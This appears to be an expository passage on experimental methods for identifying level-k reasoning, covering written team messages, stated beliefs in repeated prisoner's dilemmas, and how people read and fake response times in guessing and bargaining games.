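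*Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests* (Wang, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with 72 students in Virginia. Beliefs about level-0 players were similar on average but varied more, and only 37% of the students who stated a belief said exactly 50. A player who starts from 60 and takes two steps chooses 27, so a model that starts everyone at 50 could easily assign her the wrong level.

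The same students played the extreme version of the 11–20 game, in which choosing the 19 counts as nine steps of reasoning. The coders judged from the messages and choices that 31 of the 72 were level 0. Only 12 of those 31 chose the 20, and eight chose the 19. This is direct evidence that some apparent level-9 players weren't reasoning in steps.

Messages have their own weaknesses. Having to persuade someone may make a player think further than usual, and a good reasoner who writes little will get a low rating. In the guessing game, only 35 of the 72 students revealed where their reasoning started. Writing also adds to response times, so a researcher who wants both kinds of data should collect them in separate games of the same type.

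Written reasoning can also fail to match the choice that follows it. Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, tested this with four language models, which can write out their reasoning before they answer. When the models were told their opponent's level, the depth of their written reasoning almost always matched the depth of their action. When they had to work out the level from the opponent's past moves, the two diverged if the moves were noisy. At the shallowest and deepest levels, they diverged even without noise. At the deepest level, the models usually identified the opponent correctly in writing, but in 64 of 80 trials they then made the level-0 choice.

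### Stated beliefs

Asking players what they expected their opponents to do may distinguish those who make the same choice for different reasons. In *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games*, Gill and Rosokha (2026) combined data on the choices and beliefs of 394 students at Purdue University. The students played 25 prisoner's dilemma games with a series of partners, and each game lasted a random number of rounds. Before each game, they picked one of ten strategies, such as always defecting or copying the partner's last move. In the first and last games, they also estimated how many other students would pick each strategy, and earned more for accurate estimates.

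A level-1 player expects all ten strategies to be equally common and picks a good response. A level-2 player expects the others to choose as level-1 players would. When cooperation paid little, always defecting was the best response to both beliefs, so that choice couldn't distinguish level 1 from level 2. One student who chose it expected everyone else to defect too, which matched level 2. Another expected half to defect and half to use a strategy that starts by cooperating, which matched neither level.

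Gill and Rosokha had to decide how far a player could stray from a level's exact predictions and still be assigned to that level. With too little tolerance for error, almost nobody would fit either level, and with too much, most people would fit both. They chose the tolerance that assigned the most students to a single level. It let players fall about 11% short of the best available payoff for their choice and for their stated beliefs.

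| Classification | First game | Last game |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 only | 15% | 8% |
| Level 2 only | 20% | 33% |
| Both levels fit | 35% | 26% |
| Neither level fits | 31% | 34% |

Even with stated beliefs, about a third of the students fitted both levels in the first game. Among those who fitted only one, students with better scores on a reasoning test were more likely to be classified as level 2, which gives the classification some independent support.

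The increase in level 2 over time is harder to interpret, because someone who has met many defectors will expect defection from experience, without working out what a level-1 player would do. In the first game, experience with other students can't explain the beliefs, but the students stated them after choosing a strategy, so some may have picked beliefs that justified their choice. A stated belief is therefore useful evidence of what a player expected, but not of how many steps of reasoning led her to expect it.

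### When other people can see the clock

All these tests assume that players have no reason to disguise how they decide. They might have one if other people can see their response times and learn from them.

Frydman and Krajbich (2022) showed in *Using Response Times to Infer Others' Private Information* that people learn from other people's response times. Students in groups of eight took turns guessing which of two answers was correct, and earned $1 for a correct guess. Each student saw a private hint that was right two thirds of the time, along with the earlier students' guesses.

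When a student followed the majority, her choice alone couldn't show whether her hint agreed with it. Her response time helped, because students took 1.9 seconds on average when the hint agreed and 3.9 seconds when it didn't.

In half of the rounds, students could also see how long the others had taken. When a student's hint contradicted the previous student's choice, she followed her own hint 66% of the time if that choice had been slow and 33% of the time if it had been fast. In rounds without the times, she did so 43% of the time after slow choices and 38% after fast ones. Neuroscience News describes another experiment in which observers who saw only the options and decision times could work out how someone liked to share money, though they did better when they also saw the decisions.

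Students who took longer to respond in Frydman and Krajbich's experiment weren't more accurate, so a long response time was a sign of conflict, not better thinking. This may not hold in other experiments. In Medical Xpress' *When to break from the herd* (2021), Krajbich said researchers still need to find out when fast decisions signal confidence and when they signal thoughtlessness.

The students' response times were much the same whether or not others could see the times, so there was no sign of faking. But faking wouldn't have earned the students anything, since each student's pay depended only on her own answer.

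Bargaining gives people a reason to fake their response times. In experiments by Arkady Konovalov and Ian Krajbich, buyers took longer to reject a price when they were giving up more by rejecting it. A seller who notices a slow rejection can infer that the buyer wants the item and keep the price high, so the buyer gains by rejecting quickly. The buyers in these experiments manipulated their timing under some conditions but not others.

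The same incentive would exist in the 11–20 game if opponents could see each other's response times before choosing. A player who seemed to have asked for 20 without thinking might lead her opponent to ask for 19, and she could then win the bonus with 18. A fast response would no longer be good evidence of a low level of reasoning.

Rewarding the measure causes a similar problem. Suppose 60% of reasoners and 30% of guessers take longer than 40 seconds, so a long time favours reasoning by 2 to 1. If an experimenter then pays a bonus for long times, and half of the quick guessers wait to earn it, 65% of guessers will take that long. If the reasoners don't change, a long time becomes slight evidence against reasoning.

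A player can easily fake a slow response by waiting. Faking a fast one is harder because, as Frydman and Krajbich point out, someone who is already deciding efficiently can't speed up without making more mistakes. Edits and lookups are also easy to fake. Anyone who knows the level-k model can click on 50, 33 and 22 in turn, or open the opponent's boxes without using what is inside. If experimenters pay for provisional choices, a false edit slightly lowers a player's expected earnings, but only while she leaves a number selected that she thinks is less likely to win.

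Experimenters can remove most of players' incentive to alter their process data by keeping the data private and never basing pay on them. If opponents have to see response times, the experimenter could hide the times of some randomly chosen players and compare them with the rest. A model fitted to the players with hidden times may not work for the others, even if both groups make the same choices.
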